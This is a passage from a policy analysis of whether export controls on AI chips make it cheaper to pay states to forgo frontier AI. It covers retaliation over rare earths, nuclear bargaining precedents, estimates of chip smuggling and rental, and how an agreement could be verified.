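Export controls that halve a state's odds of success save money unless the state comes to value success at least twice as highly. If the odds fall only from 60% to 50%, a 20% rise in *V* is enough to bring the state's price back to 55, where it was before the controls. China is probably closer to this second case, at least if success means matching American models half a year late.

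For a country with almost no chance of building frontier AI, the extra motive hardly matters. If its odds are 1%, doubling *V* to 200 raises its average gain to only 2, less than the 5 it would have to spend. Such a country may deeply resent the controls, but paying it to hold back would cost no more than before.

### Galileo and the wish for independence

Europe paid heavily for an independent satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though nobody had denied it access to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Europeans could already use GPS for free in the 1990s, but the US military ran it, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and could withhold it in a crisis. The European Commission proposed a separate system in 1999, and European governments approved it in 2002 over the Pentagon's objections. France's president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that Europe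 would otherwise become a vassal of the United States. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, and the European Union budgeted about €7 billion for it and a smaller companion system for 2014 to 2020 alone.

European governments also wanted work for their aerospace companies and a system under civilian control, so fear of being denied access explains only part of that spending. But they still valued a domestic service when a free foreign one should have made it nearly worthless. Europe had the engineers and the money to succeed, so its wish for independence led to an actual programme.

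Something similar has begun to happen with AI, this time after access was actually denied. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Chatham House sees the growth of national AI programmes as a response to American unpredictability, and thinks middle powers should be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control.

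Most of these countries can't build their own frontier AI the way Europe built its own satellite navigation system. Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and they recommend cheaper insurance, such as negotiating guaranteed access, using downloadable models, and running models on domestic computers. They also suggest pooling resources within a region, which could affect the price of restraint more, since several states with negligible odds on their own might have a real chance together.

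China's own wish for independence may also have grown. According to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But that drive began before the controls, so they may have raised *V* by less than China's present determination suggests.

### What denial costs the country that imposes it

When denial lowers the price of an agreement from 15 to 5, it is worth doing for this purpose only if it costs the government that imposes it less than 10. Enforcement is probably the smallest of that government's costs. The annual budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was about $190 million in 2024, which is tiny compared with the chip trade it polices.

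Lost sales are a larger cost of export controls. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, after Washington required a license to export the H20 and left it with chips it could not sell. American companies and their shareholders bear most of this loss, so officials may not count it as a cost to the government. The loss is also smaller when chips are scarce and Nvidia can sell its output elsewhere.

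Some of these costs may not belong in the calculation. If American officials would keep the controls anyway, for military reasons or to preserve a lead in AI, any reduction in the price of restraint comes at no extra cost. The full costs count only against controls that a government adopts or tightens to get a cheaper agreement.

The cost of retaliation is the hardest to estimate because the target decides how much to retaliate. China can retaliate more than most countries because it dominates the supply of several minerals that American manufacturers need. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites American government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite.

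### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, it put export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

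When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested this was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets. Rhodium points out that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be no such trade.

The United States and China made a clearer exchange in the autumn. At the end of September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company at least half owned by them. In October, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added others on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce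 Extended Two Months* (2026).

Both governments kept to this exchange for the full year. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended its suspension until 10 January 2027 without withdrawing or changing the rule (the law firm Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). China announced a matching extension the same day (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

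A week later BIS released its rule on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after that. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its December 2024 mineral ban to 27 January 2027 instead of retaliating.

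Beijing had reasons to hold back. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, and that China needs to stop the United States from adding more controls. But China has given up very little of its leverage. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in place.

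These events show that retaliation can do enough harm to make Washington give up a control. It's unclear how much of that harm is due to the chip controls alone, because the two governments were also fighting over tariffs, and the April 2025 rare-earth controls followed a tariff announcement. The events of November 2026 also show that a major new control doesn't always bring immediate retaliation, although Beijing could still retaliate when the suspensions expire in January.

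The threat of retaliation can also deter Washington from imposing new controls. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a set of expert comments from September 2025, one contributor says that the risk of losing rare-earth licenses was making the administration less willing to expand chip controls. Lawyers now advise exporters that the start date of the Affiliates Rule may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy (The National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026).

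China obtained relief from American controls by restricting mineral exports and then suspending the restrictions. Denying chips is meant to let the United States bargain in the same way. Smaller countries lack China's hold over minerals, so the United States can deny them chips with much less risk of retaliation. But their restraint was mostly cheap to buy in the first place, so denial also saves less money.

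### How the cost of building sets the payment

The economics of paying a state not to build something comes mostly from work on nuclear weapons. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel studies a rising state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would lose power if it did. The two bargain repeatedly with no fixed end, and the rising state can pay to start building at any point.

As in Benson and Wen's model, the rival offers nothing when the state would lose more than it gained by building. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a page from Spaniel's own course, adds that the rival also offers nothing when it can credibly threaten preventive war. In other cases the rival does better to offer the state enough not to build, so the theory does not easily explain why a state would build anyway.

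In a simplified version, the necessary payment falls as the cost of building rises. Suppose weapons would bring the state 20 a year from next year onwards, and it values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's. Those gains are worth 180 today, so if building costs 90, the programme is worth 90 overall. A payment of 9 a year, starting at once and continuing indefinitely, is worth the same. If controls raise the cost to 135, the necessary payment falls to 4.5 a year. At a cost of 180, the programme is no longer worth running and no payment is needed.

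This is the best theoretical support for the claim that denial makes restraint cheaper. It also shows why such agreements can last without much trust, which is Spaniel's main conclusion. The payments are worth as much to the state as building would be, so it has no reason to cheat. Its rival keeps paying because the state would otherwise start to build.

The example assumes that building always succeeds and that denial doesn't change the value of the weapons. Neither assumption holds for AI, so the theory supports the claim that lower odds make restraint cheaper if *V* is fixed, but not if *V* changes.

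### The commitment problem

The payer keeps paying because the state could otherwise build, as in Stafford and Trager's model of an AI race. In the example, a payment of 9 is enough only because the state expects it every year. If both sides know that the state won't be able to build next year, the payer has no reason to pay after this year. The offer is then worth 9 and building now is worth 90, so the state builds.

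Political scientists call this a commitment problem because the payer wants to promise future payments but can't make the promise believable. Spaniel treats it as one of two main reasons states acquire nuclear weapons even though better deals exist. A state that expects to lose the ability to build them may do so while it still can, according to the abstract of his 2016 Stanford FSI talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*.

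Export controls that tighten over time could give a government a reason to hurry now, because it would expect to have fewer chips next year. China's stockpiling of memory before the December 2024 restrictions fits this pattern, although any buyer might stock up before a shortage.

Another nuclear model supports a similar warning. In it, a state works on a bomb while a rival watches, and the rival attacks only when success seems imminent. According to the summary published by the Rising Powers Initiative, policies meant to reduce proliferation by delaying programmes "may instead encourage it". One plausible reason is that delay removes the pressure for a deal. If a programme looks years from success, the rival can wait, and the state continues its work in the meantime.

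The usual remedy is to let the state keep some of its capability until the payer has delivered. For example, under its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme but did not have to dismantle its reactors at once. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The consortium never finished either reactor. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret uranium programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

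Libya shows the risk of giving up everything first. It agreed to abandon its weapons programmes in December 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi with the help of NATO air power. Libya was still far from completing a bomb in 2003, so keeping the programme might not have saved him. North Korean officials have nevertheless cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

A state that honours a promise not to build frontier AI loses its ability to threaten a restart, even if the agreement doesn't require it to dismantle anything. A state can store plutonium for decades, but if it switches off a data centre for three years, the chips will be outdated and the state's best researchers will probably have left. Export controls make this happen sooner, because the state can't replace the old chips.

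For this reason, a state under strict controls might ask for more money in advance than the basic sum implies, or for benefits that the payer would be worse off withdrawing. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, concludes that rewards tend to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards protect the payer, but to protect the recipient as well, the agreement has to leave the payer worse off if it stops the payments.

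### Paying states to start

A state can also begin a programme in order to give it up in exchange for concessions. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) examines states that used nuclear technology short of a bomb to extract concessions from more powerful ones. He finds that a rudimentary programme doesn't frighten anyone, while a state with an advanced one struggles to make a believable promise to stop. Bargaining works best in between, when a state has just enough capability to make its threat believable and can still offer convincing assurances. He places that point around the ability to produce the material for a weapon.

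Paying states according to their odds of reaching frontier AI would reward them for starting programmes in order to be paid to stop. Suppose a state with no programme could reach odds of 10% by spending 3 units on preparation, then ask for 5 to stop, for a profit of 2. If export controls on chips raised the cost of preparation to 6, the state would lose 1 and presumably wouldn't try. But the controls mainly deter states that haven't started. A state that already has the chips and engineers has paid for its preparation and can set its own price for stopping.

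A payer could avoid the problem by giving every state the same benefits whether or not it has a programme, roughly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with civilian nuclear technology. No state would then gain from starting a programme, but the payer would have to reward many countries that would never have built anything.

Easing controls can create the same bad incentive. Rhodium describes a "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States would let Nvidia sell better chips in China as Chinese chips improved. Each advance by Huawei would bring China a better domestic chip and access to a better American one, so the policy would give Beijing another reason to subsidise Huawei. The old policy of keeping the limit on permitted chips fixed did not create this incentive, although it left more of the Chinese market to Huawei.

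### What happened when governments tried this with nuclear weapons

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) offers some of the best evidence that outside pressure can stop programmes before they start. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology without full inspections. Miller treats this as when the threat of sanctions became credible. He used global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

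He found that sanctions since the late 1970s had generally failed to stop programmes already under way, but that states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security had become less likely to start one. South Korea and Taiwan had begun theirs earlier, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and both gave way under American pressure. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976.

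Miller attributes the low success rate of sanctions to a selection effect. Leaders who would suffer badly from sanctions foresee them and never begin the conduct that would trigger them, so sanctions fall only on isolated states that have decided they can bear them. Looking only at those states makes sanctions seem ineffective because it leaves out the leaders who were deterred.

Chip controls could also have hidden successes. China, a large and determined state, has gone ahead despite them, but if any other government has quietly dropped an AI programme for fear of losing American chips, outsiders would probably never hear of it. However, a threat can only deter governments that know about it, and the United States has not threatened to cut off countries merely for trying to build frontier AI. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, but BIS never enforced it.

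That difference limits how far Miller's result supports denial. The sanctions he studied were conditional, so a state could keep its aid by forgoing nuclear weapons. Chip controls apply to Chinese companies whatever China promises, so China can't avoid them through restraint. In the example, a believable threat to take away 10 from any state that tries would cut the price from 15 to 5, the same reduction as halving the odds. If the threat works, the government making it doesn't have to carry it out and so loses very little. Controls already in force keep causing losses for the government that imposes them, which also has less left to threaten with.

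Conditional threats would presumably work best on countries that depend on American technology, such as the United Arab Emirates. A threat to cut off chips would have much less effect on China, which has already lost access to most of the best ones.

In *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), Rupal Mehta studies why some states abandon nuclear programmes they have already begun. She compares states that stopped with states that carried on, and examines Iran and North Korea in detail. She finds that rewards from the United States help persuade states to stop, and that with hostile states they work best when combined with a credible threat of military force. This fits with Miller's findings, since stopping a programme that a state has already paid for seems to take more than economic pressure. Mehta's findings also suggest that paid restraint and coercion often work together, so the choice between them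 may be less sharp than the sum implies.

Mehta's evidence has a selection problem of its own, because American officials choose which governments receive offers. Rewards will look more effective than they are if offers go mostly to governments that already seem willing to stop, and less effective if they go mostly to the hardest cases. Statistical controls can reduce this bias but not remove it, particularly because at most a few dozen states have ever worked on nuclear weapons.

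The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in some important ways. Nuclear weapons don't raise a country's income, and their main value is security, which the United States can provide through an alliance instead. Frontier AI might also bring economic growth, which a security guarantee can't replace. Also, private companies develop most AI, so a government that promised restraint would give up its companies' business as well as its own programme.

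In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Volpe add that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and that outsiders can observe its facilities. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's other weapons, but checking AI models could expose commercial and military secrets across much of its economy. A state that accepts inspection gives up some of that secrecy too, so the price of a verified promise would be higher than *pV* − *C*.

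The nuclear evidence suggests that the credible prospect of losing something valuable has kept dependent states from starting a programme, but has had much less effect on states already committed to one. Neither the book nor the article measured whether states under technology controls later accepted smaller payments, which advocates of a cheaper bargain would need to show.

### Lifting controls as the payment

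Once controls are in place, the denier can offer to lift them in exchange for restraint. It gives up unusually little by doing so, because American companies regain sales, BIS has less to enforce, and the target may drop its retaliation. The target may nevertheless value the relief highly. In effect, the denier has created a concession that did not exist before, but other governments can see this too and may refuse to treat the return of something they used to have as a favour.

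American officials have already traded relief from export controls for things other than AI restraint. When they reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, they claimed for the first time that it had been a bargaining chip all along, according to Rhodium. Relief that Washington trades for magnets is no longer available to trade for restraint. Rhodium distinguishes controls used as bargaining chips from "foundational" ones, which are meant to hold back China's own production and above all cover chipmaking tools. It expected the administration to keep the foundational controls.

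A more basic problem with giving chips as relief is that it restores the odds the deal was supposed to keep low. If a state signs at the lower price of 5 and the controls then end, its odds return to 20%, and it would again want 15 to stay in the agreement. The denier saves money only if it can reimpose the controls quickly, before the state has trained much on the chips it bought.

Paying the state for restraint may even cost more after the controls are lifted than it did before they were imposed, because the state will remember them. Rhodium expects Chinese developers to keep supporting domestic chips as insurance against another crackdown unless the United States rescinds its controls completely, which Rhodium thinks is unlikely. If *V* rose to 200 under the controls and stays there after the odds return to 20%, the price is 35, more than twice what it was before the controls.

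The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows a way around part of this problem. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and its stock of low-enriched uranium by 98%. In return, the United States and other governments lifted sanctions on oil and banking, which gave Iran access to about $50 billion of its own money by the US Treasury's estimate. This relief was valuable to Iran but did not supply the technology that the agreement restricted. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the chip controls and lift other restrictions, such as tariffs or limits on investment. The agreement also illustrates the commitment problem, because the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored the sanctions even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

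A country that restricts chip exports could also choose which chips to release. The H20, for instance, is poorly suited to training large models, but its memory makes it very good at inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Selling such chips might therefore help a country's ordinary economy more than it raises the country's odds of building frontier AI. But inference chips can also help with frontier development. Chatham House attributes some of DeepSeek's success to synthetic data, which developers produce by running existing models, and a company that can serve more customers also has more money for training. Rhodium objects that inference chips would relieve the more pressing shortage in China, where the government wants AI used throughout the economy, including in factories and logistics.

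Supervised access avoids more of the problem. Chatham House suggests that governments control who can use a model, what queries they can run and on what scale, and that they verify who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. The state's odds can then stay at 10%, as with rented computing abroad.

But the state will discount a benefit that someone else can switch off. If it would gain 8 from secure access but thinks there is an even chance of losing that access soon after signing, it might value the offer at only 4, less than the 5 it needs. The payer could add cash or bind itself not to withdraw access. A binding guarantee would reassure the state but remove the payer's easiest way to punish it for breaking its promise.

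## Smuggling and rented computing under denial, cheating under a deal

If a state paid to forgo frontier AI breaks its promise, the payer can stop the payments. A government that withholds chips has nothing similar to withdraw, because the other state has promised nothing and has already lost its legal supply. That state will evade the controls whenever it easily can, while a state under a deal has to weigh what it would lose if inspectors caught it cheating.

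### What evasion pays

In the earlier example, controls cut a state's odds of success from 20% to 10%. Success is worth 100 to the state, so each percentage point is worth 1. If smuggled chips raise its odds to 13% and add 1 to its costs, the state gains 2 overall. Its price of restraint then rises from 5 to 7, so smuggling undoes part of the saving expected from denial.

The state risks very little. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The legal risk falls mainly on intermediaries, who earn the difference between the legal price and the illicit one. Epoch AI lists a seller who reportedly got $103 million for about 2,000 chips that the manufacturer priced at around $50 million. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that several documented cases could each have led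 to penalties of more than $200 million. A one-in-four chance of a $200 million penalty amounts to an expected penalty of $50 million, nearly all of the seller's $53 million gain. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to $10 million.

The true chance is probably closer to the second figure. CNAS finds that people who smuggle American technology to China have rarely faced penalties. It also estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

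A state that has signed a deal has more to lose. Suppose it receives yearly payments that are still worth 15 to it, and considers a secret programme that would cost 5 and, because it must be hidden, have only a 15% chance of success. If inspectors catch it in time, which happens with probability *d*, it loses both the programme and the payments. Cheating then brings the state (1 − *d*) × 15 on average, against an expected loss of 5 + *d* × 15. The two are equal when *d* is one-third, so even fairly weak inspections would be enough to deter cheating.

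The inspectors would have to do better under other terms:

| How the other side pays | Odds of a secret programme | Payments still to lose | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, in cash | 15% | 15 | 33% |
| Yearly, but the state already holds chips it can misuse | 30% | 15 | 56% |
| All in advance, in cash | 15% | 0 | 67% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a deal needs good inspectors if it hands over chips or pays everything at the start.

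### How many chips got through

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers modelled two supply routes, taking order sizes and numbers of companies from press reports where they could, and ran the model many times with different guesses for the rest. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

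Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For one estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or disappeared, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and guessed that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the other, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000.

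The two results are not fully independent, because both methods use some of the same press reports and the second draws on CNAS's model. The guess about what share of diversion is discovered also matters a great deal, and Epoch AI thinks the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

By the same estimate, smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, particularly the April 2025 restriction on the H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. Smuggling therefore replaces some of the legal supply that denial cuts off.

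China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' customs figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling. Drawing on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that restricted chips were still reaching China.

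Courts have confirmed very little of this. The American company Hao Global's plea deal accounted for 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median. A much larger prosecution accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI discounts these unproven allegations somewhat in its model. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that the current administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026.

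### Megaspeed

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 until November 2025, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or been in storage or transit. Epoch AI counts them among its allegations but says it's possible that none were diverted.

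American officials have confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed but have not confirmed that it committed a crime. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the authorities had not disclosed any charges as of mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

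The most serious allegation comes from a single unnamed Indonesian official, quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said police had searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks but no processors, and that investigators believed much of the company's hardware had gone on to China. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

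Nvidia's account of its checks on Megaspeed has changed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's facilities and counted every unit, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, and that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. But he said of smuggling in general, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

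Megaspeed wanted to keep buying from the manufacturer, but could still stop it from opening boxes. An inspector with no commercial leverage over a company and no treaty to appeal to would presumably see less.

### Renting chips and copying outputs

Renting chips in another country was probably a more useful way around the controls than smuggling them. Until the rule of November 2026, a Chinese company could generally do this without breaking the law, so it faced almost no expected penalty. In August 2026, BIS was still working out where Chinese companies were renting, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

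Estimates of how much computing China rents vary even more widely than estimates of how much it smuggles. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and suggests that the true figure is probably near the bottom. It also cites a ChinaTalk estimate of about 1 million. The ChinaTalk estimate is about 50% higher than Epoch AI's median for smuggling, but the bottom of the range only matches that median. These figures therefore suggest but don't prove that China rented more computing than it smuggled.

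ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total computing power, including what it rents from Western cloud companies. Adding up the known sources of chips gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and working backwards from the country's AI workloads gives 2.8 million. The close match lends some support to the total, but neither method can distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones by their workloads.

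How companies used the rented chips is better evidence. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Rented clusters also come with matching hardware, electricity and staff, which smuggled chips lack. For frontier training, renting therefore probably weakened the controls more than smuggling did, even if it supplied no more chips.

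Renting is also easier to stop, because a data centre can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. However, it is hard to know who the customer is. ChinaTalk argues that the American government can't tell how much computing power China uses unless cloud companies have to check their customers' identities. Infobae reports that in 2026 Nvidia asked its buyers not to rent more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies. A buyer that complied could still have rented them a very large cluster.

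Copying the outputs of American models doesn't require access to American chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, June 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train their own models. Nobody knows how much the companies gained. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied material and once without it. They don't have the companies' data, and most don't have the hundreds of millions of dollars the experiment would cost.

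Chip controls make it more attractive to copy a frontier model by training on its answers, because copying saves a developer's scarce computing power. A deal that pays a state with access to frontier models could make copying easier, since the state can collect the models' answers. Unless the provider watches for copying, the payment could raise the odds that the state develops frontier AI.

### What inspectors caught in North Korea and Iran

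IAEA inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration soon after they first arrived in 1992. The government claimed to have separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear site to watch the frozen plants. The plutonium freeze held for eight years, until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002.

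During the same period, North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's supply network. The inspectors missed this because the agreement had them watching the frozen plutonium plants. American intelligence agencies detected it, and the United States confronted North Korea in October 2002. Outsiders could only guess at the programme's size until November 2010, when North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant that its officials said held 2,000 centrifuges. Intelligence could also be wrong. American officials suspected a secret reactor at Kumchang-ri, but when they visited in 1999 they found empty tunnels.

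The 2015 agreement with Iran let the IAEA see much more. Inspectors measured enrichment continuously and monitored both the uranium supply, from the mines onwards, and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges.

The monitoring caught small breaches. Twice in 2016 the IAEA found Iran less than a tonne over its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, and Iran sent the excess abroad. Otherwise, the agency reported that Iran kept to the main limits until about a year after the United States withdrew in May 2018. When Iran went over its limit on enriched uranium in July 2019, the IAEA confirmed it the same day.

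Inspectors did miss a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Israel revealed it in September 2018, and samples taken there the next year contained traces of processed uranium. The IAEA linked the traces to work Iran had done by the early 2000s, so they aren't evidence of secret enrichment under the agreement. But Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or contaminated equipment there while inspectors were working in the country.

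Neither record can include undiscovered violations, so both may make inspection look better than it was. The two states also had different reasons to comply. Iran was already selling oil again, while North Korea's promised reactors were years behind schedule. Still, the difference in what inspectors could see probably mattered a great deal. Inspectors in North Korea watched a few declared plants while the government cheated elsewhere, whereas those in Iran also watched the supply chain.

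### Checking an AI agreement

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend an approach closer to the Iranian model. They would track AI chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. A developer can also spread a training run across many smaller sites, so inspectors who looked only for huge buildings might miss it.

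If governments let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep records of their work, and that inspectors repeat some of it to check the records. The inspectors would do this in a data centre that both sides trust, to protect commercial and military secrets. Scher and Thiergart admit that building one that the United States and China would both trust is "a tall order".

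Another suggestion requires less trust. Inspectors could connect chips in small groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could then run models that answer users' questions, which requires sending little data over the slow links, but couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but wouldn't have to see any of its code.

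Most of the methods in the survey need years of research before anyone can use them, so an AI agreement would probably be harder to check at first than Iran's enrichment limits. Inspectors could count the declared chips fairly well but would struggle to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

Inspectors would also need a complete initial list of chips, and years of smuggling make that harder to compile. If China declared its chips tomorrow, nobody could say with confidence where about 660,000 H100-equivalents had gone. Inspectors would have a declaration to test, as they did in North Korea in 1992, but no equivalent of the plutonium samples that showed North Korea's declaration was false.

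A strict limit on training runs requires a much more accurate chip count than a loose one. If China hid only 1% of the smuggled total, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, it could still complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in less than a week. A run of 10^26 operations would take a hundred times as long, which would give inspectors and intelligence agencies far more time to notice.

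Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help verification by keeping AI chips concentrated in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. The controls make the legal stock of chips easier to count, but they also encourage the growth of an illegal stock that is much harder to track.

### Chip-location checks

A reliable way to tell where a chip is would help enforce both denial and a deal. It would let a seller notice that a chip had moved to a forbidden country, and let treaty inspectors confirm that a declared chip had stayed in its declared building. Software can estimate a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart warn that the chip must protect the secret key it uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

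On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its system for verifying the identity and location of its chips. The system already covered more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia said it would continue its inspections after delivery, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026). That number is small compared with the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

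The requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that an earlier version of the system, which Nvidia introduced for its partners in Southeast Asia that month, did not by default share a chip's location with Nvidia or the American government.

A smuggler has no reason to enrol a chip, so the system mainly lets honest owners prove that they still have theirs. If every legal owner had to take part, investigators would at least know to start with the chips that stopped reporting. The location requirement in the Chip Security Act would be a step toward mandatory participation.

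A location check can't detect a forbidden rental, because a chip in Malaysia that is training a model for a Chinese company is where its owner says it is. Under denial, the seller has to rely on what the data centre reports about its customers. A treaty could add inspectors who check what the chips are computing, if the host government admits them and some of the methods Scher and Thiergart describe are ready by then.

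## How long denial and paid restraint last

Technology can make denial or paid restraint useless while the rules stay in force, and a government can abandon either one while it still works. Governments chose to drop most of the American chip controls that have ended since 2022, but falling costs may matter more over a longer period.

### Falling costs

Sytsma's August 2026 model, published by the research organisation RAND, describes how technological progress weakens controls on a dangerous AI capability. After a developer first demonstrates the capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors decide the capability is worth pursuing. The governments running the controls will tolerate some of these actors but have to restrain the others. The effort this takes grows with the number they must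 restrain, and may eventually exceed what the governments can sustain.

To illustrate how quickly this could happen, suppose the cost starts at 100 and halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of actors who want the capability. Suppose also that governments will tolerate ten actors having it and can afford to hold back 40 more.

| Years since first demonstration | Cost | Actors who want it | Actors to hold back | Actors to hold back if controls double the cost |
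|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
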